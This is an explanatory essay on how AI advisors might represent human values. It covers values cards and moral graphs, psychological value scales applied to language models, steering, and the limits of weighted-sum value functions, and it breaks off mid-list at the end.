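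Another problem is that a single word can mean different things. Suppose an AI is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could be "helpful" by giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. A phrase like "family values" might express a considered view about how to raise children or just loyalty to a political side. Klingefjord (2024), in the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, made the same complaint about "freedom", saying that people mean different things by it and that the word alone doesn't specify how or when it applies.

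Edelman and colleagues want rules about what can count as a value, but not about which values people should hold. They compare this to grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they talk about. The rules might exclude things that people want only as a means to something else, or require that a value come from dealing with real moral situations. They might also require a new value to improve demonstrably on an old one. For example, if a user says they want to live healthily, an assistant could find out whether they mean enjoying physical activity or improving their test results.

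The comparison doesn't include psychological scales or traditions, but some of the same objections apply to them. A score of 5 for dependability is thin because it contains no reasons, and different people interpret the label "Confucian" differently. But a tradition in MacIntyre's sense is about as thick as an account of values can be.

### Recording what a person attends to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed one thick account in detail and tested it with members of the public in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* All three also worked on the later paper *Full-Stack Alignment*, which presents their method as its main example, so that paper is not independent support for the method.

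They start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because the person cherishes intimacy.

Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. The person must also see paying attention to them as part of living well. Each value is recorded on a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of these things. "Honesty" can therefore become several cards. One person considers how strong the evidence is for what they are about to claim, another looks for wording that the listener won't misunderstand, and another notices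 whether their words match what they feel.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews people to make the cards. It might ask about a time when they lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it and what that person would pay attention to. If they state a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good the rule makes possible. One card, from interviews about how an AI should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, includes helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience who can give her perspective. A designer working with broad values might instead write "authority" and "tradition".

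### Deciding which value is wiser

An AI with a set of cards still needs a way to choose which one to use. Klingefjord and colleagues ask which values are wiser. They reject both voting for the most popular values and averaging everyone's, because people live in different circumstances and their values can improve as they learn.

In their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B. A might clarify what was really important about B, or balance it with something else that matters. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see when each should take priority. The definition does not depend on an ultimate principle such as Kant's categorical imperative or the greatest happiness, which is why the method does not use ethical theories as units either.

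To collect these judgments, the researchers have GPT-4 write short stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants read three of them and judge whether each character became wiser. If most people agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the wiser one and label it with the context, which produces a network called a moral graph. They rank the values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other values that score highly. If some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, the support for A also counts toward D. The researchers compare this to asking everyone to recommend the best person they know for a job and then following the chain of recommendations.

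In the care-home case, an advisor could interview the daughter instead of giving her a questionnaire. She might first say that she wants to be dependable, and that this means noticing whether she is there when her father wakes up confused and whether she is doing everything she said she would. The advisor might then ask about a time when someone in her family cared well for a dying relative. She might answer that she should notice when her father is frightened, whether a face he knows is nearby, and whether she is too tired to be gentle with him. Both descriptions could go with the same dependability score, but the second gives her things to look for when she visits a care home. The advisor could then ask whether someone who moved from the first description to the second would have learned what dependability is really about or only found an excuse for breaking a promise.

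### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the work, according to Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Each participant chose one of three questions: the one about abortion, one about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

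About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process. After seeing one value that others had judged wiser than their own and one judged less wise, 89% thought their value's position was fair. Participants were more positive than people who took part in a rival process based on voting for short statements. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which a chain of judgments about which value was wiser led back to the first value.

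Participants agreed that it is wiser for an AI to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a bulleted list of diverse viewpoints. By that standard, a list of four values or of four short arguments from different traditions would be a poor way to answer the daughter.

To test whether the cards apply to new situations, the researchers showed people some cards from their own question and some from the other two. People chose the two sets as wise at almost the same rate, 38.2% and 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalize. But if a card from a question about homework or rioters suits a girl considering an abortion just as well, the cards may be less specific to their contexts than the theory implies.

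The researchers also tested whether the method finds expertise. They identified 60 conversations with people who had had an abortion or considered one, and the most common value in these was "informed autonomy". It rose in the PageRank ranking as more judgments came in, while its ranking by direct votes fell slightly. This is encouraging, but it is a single value that came up in only 22% of those conversations, or about 13.

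### Can every moral view fit on a card?

The interview is less neutral than a grammar, because when a participant states a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule makes possible. A utilitarian can answer this easily, but a Kantian could object that a promise binds people whether or not keeping it leads to anything good, and a religious person may obey a commandment because God gave it. A participant who begins with "Abortion is murder" is making a claim about what abortion is. A card about trusted mentors may describe something this person cares about, but it omits that claim. Some of the agreement in the moral graph could therefore come from removing what people disagreed about.

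Klingefjord and colleagues reply that many apparent conflicts of values are conflicts between slogans, and that the values behind them may be compatible. They also found that people whose first answers were strongly ideological were just as likely as others to say that the values on their cards expressed what they cared about. This shows that the cards did not attribute values to people that they rejected. But people can recognize themselves in a card and still think that it omits the most important part of their view.

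The judgments of wisdom are doubtful for a similar reason. In MacIntyre's account, people convert from one tradition to another after long arguments. In the trial, people read a few short stories, and the researchers had designed GPT-4's instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. One way to check would be to have GPT-4 write equally persuasive stories in which the characters change in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations.

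The trial also did not test whether the moral graph leads to better advice, since the researchers had not yet trained a model on it. They do not know how well it would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria or China. They expect some disagreements to have no balancing value that both sides would accept. For those, they suggest voting or separate personalized models, so a designer would still have to decide how to divide people's moral views into groups.

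## What the value scales find when applied to language models

In all of these designs a language model writes the advice, and the model may have leanings of its own. If it gives loyalty little weight, it may write only a thin paragraph about the daughter's promise, whether the heading is "dependability" or "Confucianism". To identify these leanings, researchers have given models the tests that psychologists give people.

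Researchers began with Moral Foundations Theory. In 2022, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir used it to examine Delphi, a model built to judge whether actions are right or wrong. In 2023, Abdulhai and colleagues applied it to general-purpose language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work suggested larger models match people's moral and political values more closely. Newer models have not always followed that pattern.

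### Which wrongs models take seriously

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models a set of 116 one-sentence stories that psychologists published in 2015. In most of them, someone violates a single foundation. For example, an employee violates loyalty by joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and a girl violates authority by ignoring her father's orders and taking the car after her curfew. The set has one fairness foundation instead of two, adds liberty, and includes some odd but harmless acts for comparison, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of the American adults in the original study.

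The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did, but they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity) as less serious. The gap was widest for loyalty, especially with OpenAI's models. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human ratings. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further away.

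Kirgis suspects that many of the loyalty stories set loyalty against honesty, which developers train models to value. The employee who jokes about his company's bad year, for example, is telling the truth. This might explain the gap, but it may not apply to the daughter, who could keep her promise without lying. The comparison also depends on a single sample of Americans, surveyed about a decade before the models were. A model that disagrees with the average American about loyalty isn't necessarily wrong, and Kirgis leaves open whether models ought to match a human average at all.

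Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, used the original MFQ, with ratings from 0 to 5. They mainly wanted to know how models answer when playing a character, but they also tested 15 models without one. These are some of the results:

| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
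| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| Grok 4 | 3.97 | 4.32 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Average of all 15 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |

On average, the models again scored much higher on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. The contrast between GPT-4.1 and its smallest version, Nano, fits Kirgis's finding about size. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher than its smaller version on the last three values, so larger models do not always score lower on them.

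Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores look strange because three of them are exactly 2.00, with no variation, and purity scores higher than care. Costa and colleagues mention that models sometimes refused to give a valid rating when playing a character. If Sonnet also avoided many questions when it had no character to play, its scores might reflect reluctance to answer rather than a view about care. An auditor who read the scores literally would conclude that the model is nearly indifferent to suffering.

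### Schwartz profiles of newer models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They used 242 questions from the survey, on subjects such as religion, politics and money, rather than one of Schwartz's questionnaires, and marked each question as counting for or against one or more of his ten values. Each model answered every question with 625 different backgrounds, which varied the economic situation, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy. This produced about 150,000 answers per model, enough to measure how much a model's answers vary as well as where they center.

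Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models have "crystallized" into a narrow, idealized set of values outside the range of any national population. The average distance between people on their measure is 0.527. Some of the best-known models were this far from the human average:

| Model | Distance from the human average | Highest three values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
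| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.643 | Stimulation, achievement, conformity |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |

GPT-5 and Gemini fit the conclusion, but the two Claude models, the newest in the table, fit it poorly. They were only slightly further from the human average than people are from one another, and their answers varied about three times as much as was typical for the leading models. Zhang and colleagues also report that closed-source models are further from people than open-source ones. But their closed-source group includes DeepSeek and Kimi, whose weights are public, so the comparison is closer to one between large and small models.

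The highest scores also call for caution. When the researchers later tried to change the values of two small models, the stimulation scores moved only in steps of an eighth of the scale, as they would if only one or two survey questions measured stimulation. GPT-5's top value, stimulation, may therefore depend on its answers to very few questions.

Most of the leading models most closely resembled a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. But in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, unpersonalized advice was a poor match for people who value dominance. These results come from different models and different tasks, and a model that gives ambitious answers to a survey may still write cautious advice.

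Developers have released newer models since. Zhang and colleagues found that successive models from the same company can have quite different value profiles, so any such audit goes out of date quickly.

### Speaking for people with other values

A tilted default would matter less if the model could set it aside and put the case for authority or tradition when the daughter needs to hear it. The role-play study by Costa and colleagues bears on this. They gave the 15 models 100 descriptions of characters and had each model answer the MFQ ten times as each character. They then calculated two things. "Susceptibility" is how much a model's answers to a question differ from one character to another. "Robustness" is how consistently the model answers when it plays the same character again:

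robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers)

The models were about equally susceptible to the characters they were given. Their average answers typically varied by 0.7 to 1 point from character to character. Some characters produced large shifts. Compared with models that had no character to play, one character raised the average authority score across models from 2.55 to 4.58 and the average purity score from 1.95 to 4.40.

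Robustness varied far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's repeated answers differed by about 0.01 points and DeepSeek V3's by about 0.3. These figures come from a setting that keeps randomness low. Robustness fell quickly as randomness rose, so an ordinary chatbot may be less steady than the figures suggest. The researchers think companies' later training determines robustness, because the company that made a model accounts for nearly all of the variation. That is plausible, though companies also differ in many other ways.

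The study shows that a model with a low default score for authority can still answer as someone who cares deeply about it. But matching the rating such a person would give is easier than making their case well.

Giving a model a nationality as its role works less reliably. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) told six open models to answer the MFQ-2 as people from the 19 countries in Atari and colleagues' data, with 50 answers per country. Münker concludes that models understate the moral differences between cultures. Mistral 7B's results support this, since its answers to 34 of the 36 items did not differ significantly between countries. But Qwen 2.5 7B's answers differed significantly on 34 items, and they were the closest to the human data overall.

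Some of Münker's figures cannot be right as described. The paper gives one model's average difference from Japanese respondents as 4.335, but two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4. It also lists liberty among the six foundations of the MFQ-2, which has no liberty scale. The safest conclusion is that naming a country barely changes some models' answers but changes others' more, which is a reason to test a model before asking it for "the Japanese view" of care homes.

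Some values may also be harder to bring out than others. Zhang and colleagues tried to shift each of Schwartz's values in two small models through prompting, step-by-step reasoning, and further training. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a prompt moved hedonism by 0.60 and benevolence by 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. It moved tradition by only 0.19, and even training moved it by no more than 0.23. If larger models show the same pattern, an advisor could give the daughter a lively case for independence and a perfunctory one for family custom, and she would have no way of knowing that the difference came from the model.

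### One model, four ways of asking

All of these studies treat a model's answers to one kind of question as its profile. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, tested whether different kinds of question give the same profile. They used 35 versions of open models, 20 of them trained to follow instructions and 15 not, and questioned each in four ways:

- **Questionnaire.** The model answers the 40-item version of the PVQ.
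- **Rating.** The model reads about a situation and one possible response, then picks one of six phrases, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".
- **Choice.** The model reads the same situation with two responses and picks one. It sees every pair twice, in both orders.
- **Free answer.** The model reads the situation alone and writes briefly what should be done and why.

The last three methods use the same 5,144 situations, which come from four existing collections and range from everyday quarrels to decisions about how to deploy AI. The researchers removed randomness from the models' output and took one answer to each request, so the results don't measure how much a model's answers vary when a request is repeated.

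To get a profile from the situations, software first scored how far each prepared response supports or opposes each of Schwartz's ten values. A model's rating and choice profiles then depend on which responses it favored. For free answers, the software scored what the model wrote. The values ranked as follows, averaged over models:

| Value | Questionnaire | Rating | Choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
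| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Self-direction comes first on the questionnaire but fifth in the free answers, and universalism drops from second to ninth. Conformity is next to last on the questionnaire but first in the ratings. An auditor who saw only the questionnaire would expect these models to urge the daughter to live her own life, while their free answers suggest they would say more about kindness and safety.

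The columns average different sets of models, because many versions gave answers that the researchers could not use. The questionnaire column covers 14 versions and the free-answer column 34, which could explain some of the movement between them. However, Chetvergov and colleagues also compared the rankings within each model. The typical correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.44 between ratings and free answers. It was 0.04 between the questionnaire and free answers, so a model's questionnaire profile gave almost no information about the values in what it wrote.

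Ranks can also exaggerate the differences between values. In the ratings, all ten values score so close together that a small change could reorder them. Conformity, in first place, scores only 0.016 above self-direction, in fifth. On the questionnaire, which uses a different scale, the gap between first and fifth is 0.95.

In one situation, about a divorce, GLM-4.7 favored different advice depending on how it was tested. It gave its highest rating to a response that recommended personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won every comparison, in both orders. Asked for its own answer, the model suggested seeing a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources. Someone could easily agree with all three pieces of advice, so the results aren't contradictory. But the three profiles emphasize different values, and an average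 of them would not describe any of the answers.

### What the ratings do predict

All 17 model versions with enough usable answers tended to choose the response they had rated higher. The typical rate was about 73%, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Results for ten of the 17 passed every check the researchers had set in advance, including that the result hold up across the four collections. The two strongest results, about 84% and 86%, came from the recent Qwen 3.6 models. More capable models may therefore be more consistent, though this test did not include the largest commercial ones.

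The rate was lower, about 62%, for the collection with the longest social situations and five possible responses to each. The daughter's problem is more like those situations than like a short choice between two actions.

Two tendencies would distort an audit that ignored them. The order of the options affected the choices of all 18 versions that the researchers could properly test for this. Ministral 8B, for example, picked the first option about 66% of the time. When the researchers later offered models their own free answers alongside the prepared responses, all 17 eligible versions strongly preferred their own. The models may have been consistent, or their own answers may have been better written. In either case, a model is a poor judge of whether its advice to the daughter was balanced.

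### When the scorer picks the wrong value

Some of the movement in the free-answer column may come from the scoring software rather than the models. The software's main version found no value in almost half of the free answers. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore say the evidence is too weak to establish a shared profile across ratings and free answers, but it doesn't rule one out.

The researchers scored the same free answers in four other ways. The main version detected universalism in fewer than 5% of answers and ranked it ninth, but another version, which records only whether a value is present, ranked it first. The researchers also had people label 200 of the answers, and these labelers agreed only moderately with one another. Universalism's fall from second to ninth is therefore weak evidence that models neglect it when they write.

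In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) studied how models identify the values in people's writing. They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's values, and had models pick the value each text expresses most clearly. The 20 model runs with reliable output chose the expected value 68.3% of the time and included it in their top three guesses 89.2% of the time. In about half of the errors, the model chose a neighboring value in Schwartz's circle.

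Some confusions ran mainly in one direction. Models took universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of cases but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9%. They took tradition for conformity in 13.7% of cases and the reverse in 2.3%. If the daughter wrote that every old person deserves decent care, whether or not they have children to provide it, a model might record this claim about justice only as kindness to her father. Such an error favors benevolence over universalism, as does the free-answer column, where benevolence is first and universalism ninth, although STONIC's scorer is a different model and may make different mistakes.

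People also found the task hard. The two human annotators who labeled each text chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. The expected answers came from two AI models that had agreed with each other, and both annotators confirmed these answers for 61.1% of the texts. The annotators had a guide to Schwartz's definitions, while the models got only the names of the values. Definitions might therefore prevent some of the models' errors, though the best model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 85.9% without them.

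Systematic confusion between neighboring values could affect more than audits. It could change the results of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's advisor, which has a model decide which values a question involves, and of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which used a model to pick out the values it counted.

### Looking inside the model

Yu and colleagues examined the activations of 14 open models instead of relying on what the models wrote. They started with the stories Kirgis used, expanded the set to about 200 for each of five foundations, and ran them through the models. For each foundation, they took the average activation for its stories and subtracted the average for the other stories, which gave a direction like the ones Poole and Jahanbakhsh used for steering.

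The researchers checked the directions against Reddit posts that people had already labeled by foundation. Posts about loyalty, for example, should lie further along the loyalty direction than other posts. All five directions worked in all seven base models, which had been trained only to predict text. Models apparently learn from ordinary writing to tell the foundations apart, before anyone trains them to behave well. Later training strengthened some of the distinctions and weakened others.

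The separation was sometimes slight. For every foundation, a randomly chosen post about it lay further along its direction than a randomly chosen post about something else over 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Authority tended to be the most distinct foundation and loyalty the least.

Yu and colleagues then steered the models along each direction. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's MFQ-2 answers rose or fell almost in proportion to the strength of the steering. Answers to a Schwartz questionnaire and a question about political ideology also moved in ways that fit the psychology of the foundations. The foundation directions therefore have a causal effect on the answers.

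Yu and colleagues see this as support for Moral Foundations Theory against Gray's view that all moral judgment is about harm. That claim goes further than the evidence, because they sorted the stories by foundation before looking for directions. A model that only distinguished stories by topic, such as governments, families or sex, would probably yield separate directions too, and this would be compatible with Gray's view.

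The more useful result for a designer may be that models vary widely in how strongly they respond to steering. After instruction training, the Qwen models responded only a quarter to a half as strongly as their base versions, while Llama 3.1 8B responded more than three times as strongly. A system that relies on steering to give loyalty fair consideration might work well with one model and hardly at all with another. The researchers also measured the effect mainly through questionnaires, so their results do not show how steering would change a letter of advice to the daughter.

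### Are human questionnaires valid for models?

Psychologists want a test to be reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it claims to. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to apply these standards to AI. It identifies a further requirement, "construct equivalence", which is that a word such as "values" has to mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

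There are good reasons to doubt that a questionnaire written for people measures the same thing in a language model. One MFQ-2 item asks about being upset by people who are disloyal to their country. A language model has no country, and it is at best unclear whether anything upsets it. It can answer with a number between 1 and 5, but that number cannot mean what it means for a person. The model may also have seen the questionnaire in its training data, along with articles about how liberals and conservatives answer it. Ye and colleagues warn that in such cases a model may reproduce a remembered pattern instead of showing its own tendencies.

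Another objection is that psychologists built the scales by grouping questions that people tend to answer alike, and models' answers may not group the same way. Kirgis checked this across foundations. Models that took loyalty violations seriously also tended to take authority and sanctity violations seriously, as the theory predicts. But care was strongly related to authority and sanctity and not to fairness. Kirgis thinks this is because all developers try to prevent toxic output. If so, a high care score might mean that a model reacts strongly to anything offensive, which is not what it means for a person. These correlations are rough, though, because they are based on only 21 models from six companies.

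Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can use the tests without believing that models have feelings or a moral character. They treat a "value" in a model as a regular pattern in its output. If the pattern is stable and predicts what the model will do, measuring it is useful, whatever causes it. A bank can use a credit score without a theory of borrowers' character, and an auditor could use a model's loyalty score the same way.

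Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) offer some support for this in *Teaching Values to Machines*. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values one of Schwartz's ten values, then gave them the PVQ and five other tests, on matters such as helpfulness, personality and giving to charity. The combined answers formed Schwartz's circle. The models' average similarity to the human pattern ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, where 1 means identical. The links between values and behavior also resembled those in people, with an average correlation of about 0.59.

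Once a prompt has set a model's values, the scales can predict a good deal about its other answers. This is encouraging for steering but less helpful for auditing an advisor that has no such prompt, because Yehudai and colleagues chose the values and described them in words taken from Schwartz's theory. The "behavior" was also mostly more questionnaire answers, so a model could do well by reproducing the answers psychologists expect from, say, a traditional person.

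The reply from Ye and colleagues seems right in principle, but default questionnaire profiles have not met the standard it sets. The ratings in STONIC were useful for predicting a model's choices, but the questionnaire did not predict free answers, which are what the daughter would get. It makes more sense to measure the advice directly, as *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* did when it counted models' recommendations on dilemmas about single foundations.

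An auditor could collect several hundred questions about aging parents, have the model answer each more than once, and ask people to check a sample of the value labels. Any answer options would need to appear in both orders. The profile would apply only to that model and subject. In STONIC's free answers, security came first in dilemmas about AI, while conformity and benevolence led in those about daily life.

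## Whether a tradition can be rebuilt from value weights

Some moral rules have a structure that no set of value weights can produce, so a designer cannot always replace a named tradition with a set of weights.

### What a weighted sum assumes

In shorter notation, the value weighting in the daughter's table is

V(a) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(a)

Here xᵢ(a) is how far option a serves value i, wᵢ is that value's weight, and Σ means "add up". Philosophers use the same model for reasons. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* explains that the model requires reasons to be separable, meaning that the weight of each does not depend on the others. The model has some appeal because it fits the feeling that considerations pull us in different directions. It also supports a common method in ethics, which is to test whether something matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that respect.

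Many moral views are not separable, however. People usually think that pleasure counts in favor of an act, but they may also think that a bully's enjoyment makes the bullying worse. Let x₁ be 1 if an act gives the person doing it pleasure and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the act is cruel and 0 otherwise.

- Adding pleasure to a kind act raises the score from 0 to w₁, a change of w₁. Pleasure should improve the act, so w₁ must be greater than 0.
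- Adding pleasure to a cruel act takes the score from w₂ to w₁ + w₂, which is also a change of w₁. Pleasure should make this act worse, so w₁ must be less than 0.

This view would require the weight on pleasure to be both greater and less than 0, so no weights can represent it. Including more values in the sum doesn't help if their scores stay the same when the pleasure is added, because those scores cancel out when the cases with and without the pleasure are compared.

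In the Confucian *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks Confucius whether a son is filial if he simply obeys his father. Confucius says no, because a son must protest when his father is about to do wrong. Obedience usually counts toward filial piety, but obeying a wrongful order counts against it. An advisor with a high fixed weight on obedience would wrongly favor obeying such an order, and raising the weight to make the advisor "more Confucian" would make the error worse.

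### Repairing the score

A designer could add a dimension for the combination of pleasure and cruelty. If pleasure has a weight of 2 and cruel pleasure has a further weight of −5, enjoying a kind act adds 2 points and enjoying a cruel one subtracts 3. The philosopher G. E. Moore similarly thought that the value of a whole can differ from the total value of its parts. The designer could instead let the score for pleasure turn negative when the act is cruel, which is closer to Jonathan Dancy's view that the value of a part can change with its surroundings. *Two kinds of holism about values* argues that it would be absurd to hold both that parts have fixed values and that these values simply add up, and that Moore was right to reject the second claim.

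Both repairs require something the psychological scales don't supply. Weighting each pair of values adds 45 weights for Schwartz's list of ten values, or 171 for his list of nineteen, and his questionnaires don't measure these weights. Letting the scores vary avoids the extra weights but leaves the moral reasoning to whoever scores the options, as with the care home's dependability score in the daughter's table. An advisor that only picks two values to stress never adds up a total, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

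Defenders of adding can also say that the examples start from the wrong reasons. Keeling describes a bomb with two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, that explodes only if the switches are in different positions. Two villains each plan to flip one. We should panic if exactly one of them gets past the guards, but not if both do, and no weights on "the London villain gets in" and "the Chicago villain gets in" will produce that result. But we fear the explosion itself, which is always bad. *Ethics without reasons?* similarly objects that Dancy's examples do not involve ultimate reasons. It also suggests that some reasons never change direction. For instance, causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action.

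This may rescue the additive model as a theory of ultimate reasons, but it helps the scales less, because their items are mostly about things like having a good time or obeying one's parents. If the ultimate reasons are innocent pleasure and justified obedience, someone still has to judge which pleasures are innocent and which orders are justified.

### Priorities, constraints and excluded reasons

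Some theories forbid certain trade-offs. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls put his principles in "lexical" order, which means that a later principle applies only once the earlier ones are satisfied. Equal basic liberties come first, and a society may not give up any of them for economic gains.

Weights can imitate strict priority over a limited set of cases. Suppose a tradition puts the father's safety before everything else, safety comes in whole steps, and the other values together never differ by more than 50 points between options. A weight of 51 per step then guarantees that the safer option always scores higher. But if safety can differ by a hundredth of a step, that difference adds only about half a point, and a slightly nicer room could outweigh it. A larger weight only moves the problem to smaller differences. Many people would choose the nicer room in such a case, so this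 failure may be a reason to doubt strict priority.

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are "side constraints" on what a person may do in pursuing any goal. Suppose someone will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. A score that subtracts the same amount for every killing favors killing the one. Nozick called this sort of view a "utilitarianism of rights" and objected that a side constraint forbids you to kill even to prevent more killings.

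A designer can imitate the constraint by changing the dimension to count only killings by the person who asks for advice. A strict constraint might also forbid killing one person now to avoid killing two later, and then the dimension has to count only what the person does now. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how an absolute ban on lying can become a rule that each person assigns infinite disvalue to their own lies. The designer then doesn't have to guess a large enough weight. But if both options involve lying, both score minus infinity, so the advisor can't rank telling one lie above telling two.

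Joseph Raz described reasons that are harder to imitate. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he argued that some reasons are "exclusionary", meaning that they are reasons not to act on certain other reasons, whatever the strength of those reasons. He thought that promises can work this way. Suppose the daughter's promise excludes costs to herself but not harm to her father, and that her tradition accepts three judgments:

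- If keeping him at home would cost her job, she should still keep him at home. The promise beats the job.
- If her job is safe either way but living at home would moderately harm his health, she should choose the care home. His health beats the promise.
- If she had made no promise, and the only care home that could prevent the same harm were so far away that moving there would cost her job, she could put the job first. The job beats his health.

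With fixed weights, the promise would have to weigh more than the job, the job more than his health, and his health more than the promise, which is impossible. A designer could set the job's weight to zero whenever there is a promise, but then the weights would no longer be fixed. An advisor that speaks for a tradition has to be able to represent what that tradition holds, even if someone might reject one of the three judgments, and fixed weights can't represent even these three together.

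### How people choose who gets a kidney

People without a theory use similar rules. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. Participants first discussed which facts about patients matter, then made three choices, each between two patients. The profiles listed the years of life each patient would gain, dependents, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes.

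Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, reasoning that a child's loss of a parent is terrible whether there are one or two children. Two thought dependents matter only when they are young, or when the patient is young enough to have young children. Another gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients in the first were otherwise more alike.

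Some participants added up points in difficult cases, and many said that assigning weights was the strategy closest to their own. But when the interviewers asked for the weights, participants could say only which features mattered more. Four changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their reasons. One had dismissed working hours, then decided that they might indicate a patient's quality of life.

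One participant looked first at the years of life gained, and considered dependents only if the years were close. This sounds sensible, but it can be impossible to represent with any score at all. Suppose that "close" means within four years:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 2 |

B beats A because the years are close and B has a dependent, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because a six-year gap is not close. No score can rank B above A, C above B and A above C. A designer could see this as an inconsistency that the advisor should point out, and for a kidney policy that is probably right. But an advisor that converted the rule into weights would hide the inconsistency from the person who holds the rule.

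Keswani and colleagues studied what people said about their choices and did not test how well a weighted sum would predict them. It might predict most of the choices, since people who use thresholds still tend to favor patients with more to gain. With only 20 participants and three comparisons each, the study can't reliably estimate how common each strategy is. But it shows that weights can be a poor explanation of how someone reached a decision, which matters if an advisor will give reasons.

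### The consequentializing reply

A more carefully designed value function can do much better. Act-consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" another theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which act-consequentialism gives the same verdicts. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes the philosopher James Dreier's method for doing this, which is to count whatever features of an action the theory treats as morally relevant among its consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding that consequence takes priority over everything else.

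The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* takes the view that people should keep the Ten Commandments because God wills it, and recasts it as a ranking of outcomes. Outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment rank above those in which the agent breaks one. Murder and lying are still wrong in the new version, but God's will no longer explains why.

The method can handle side constraints, too. Suppose Abe could prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Douglas Portmore, who has developed the approach in detail, argues that people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Abe should therefore prefer the outcome in which he keeps his promise, even though an outsider might prefer the one with fewer broken promises. If no explanation of this kind is available, the consequentializer can rank the outcomes of all the acts a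 theory permits above the outcomes of those it forbids.

Brown proves that the method has limits if everyone must share a single ranking. Three kinds of theory resist it:

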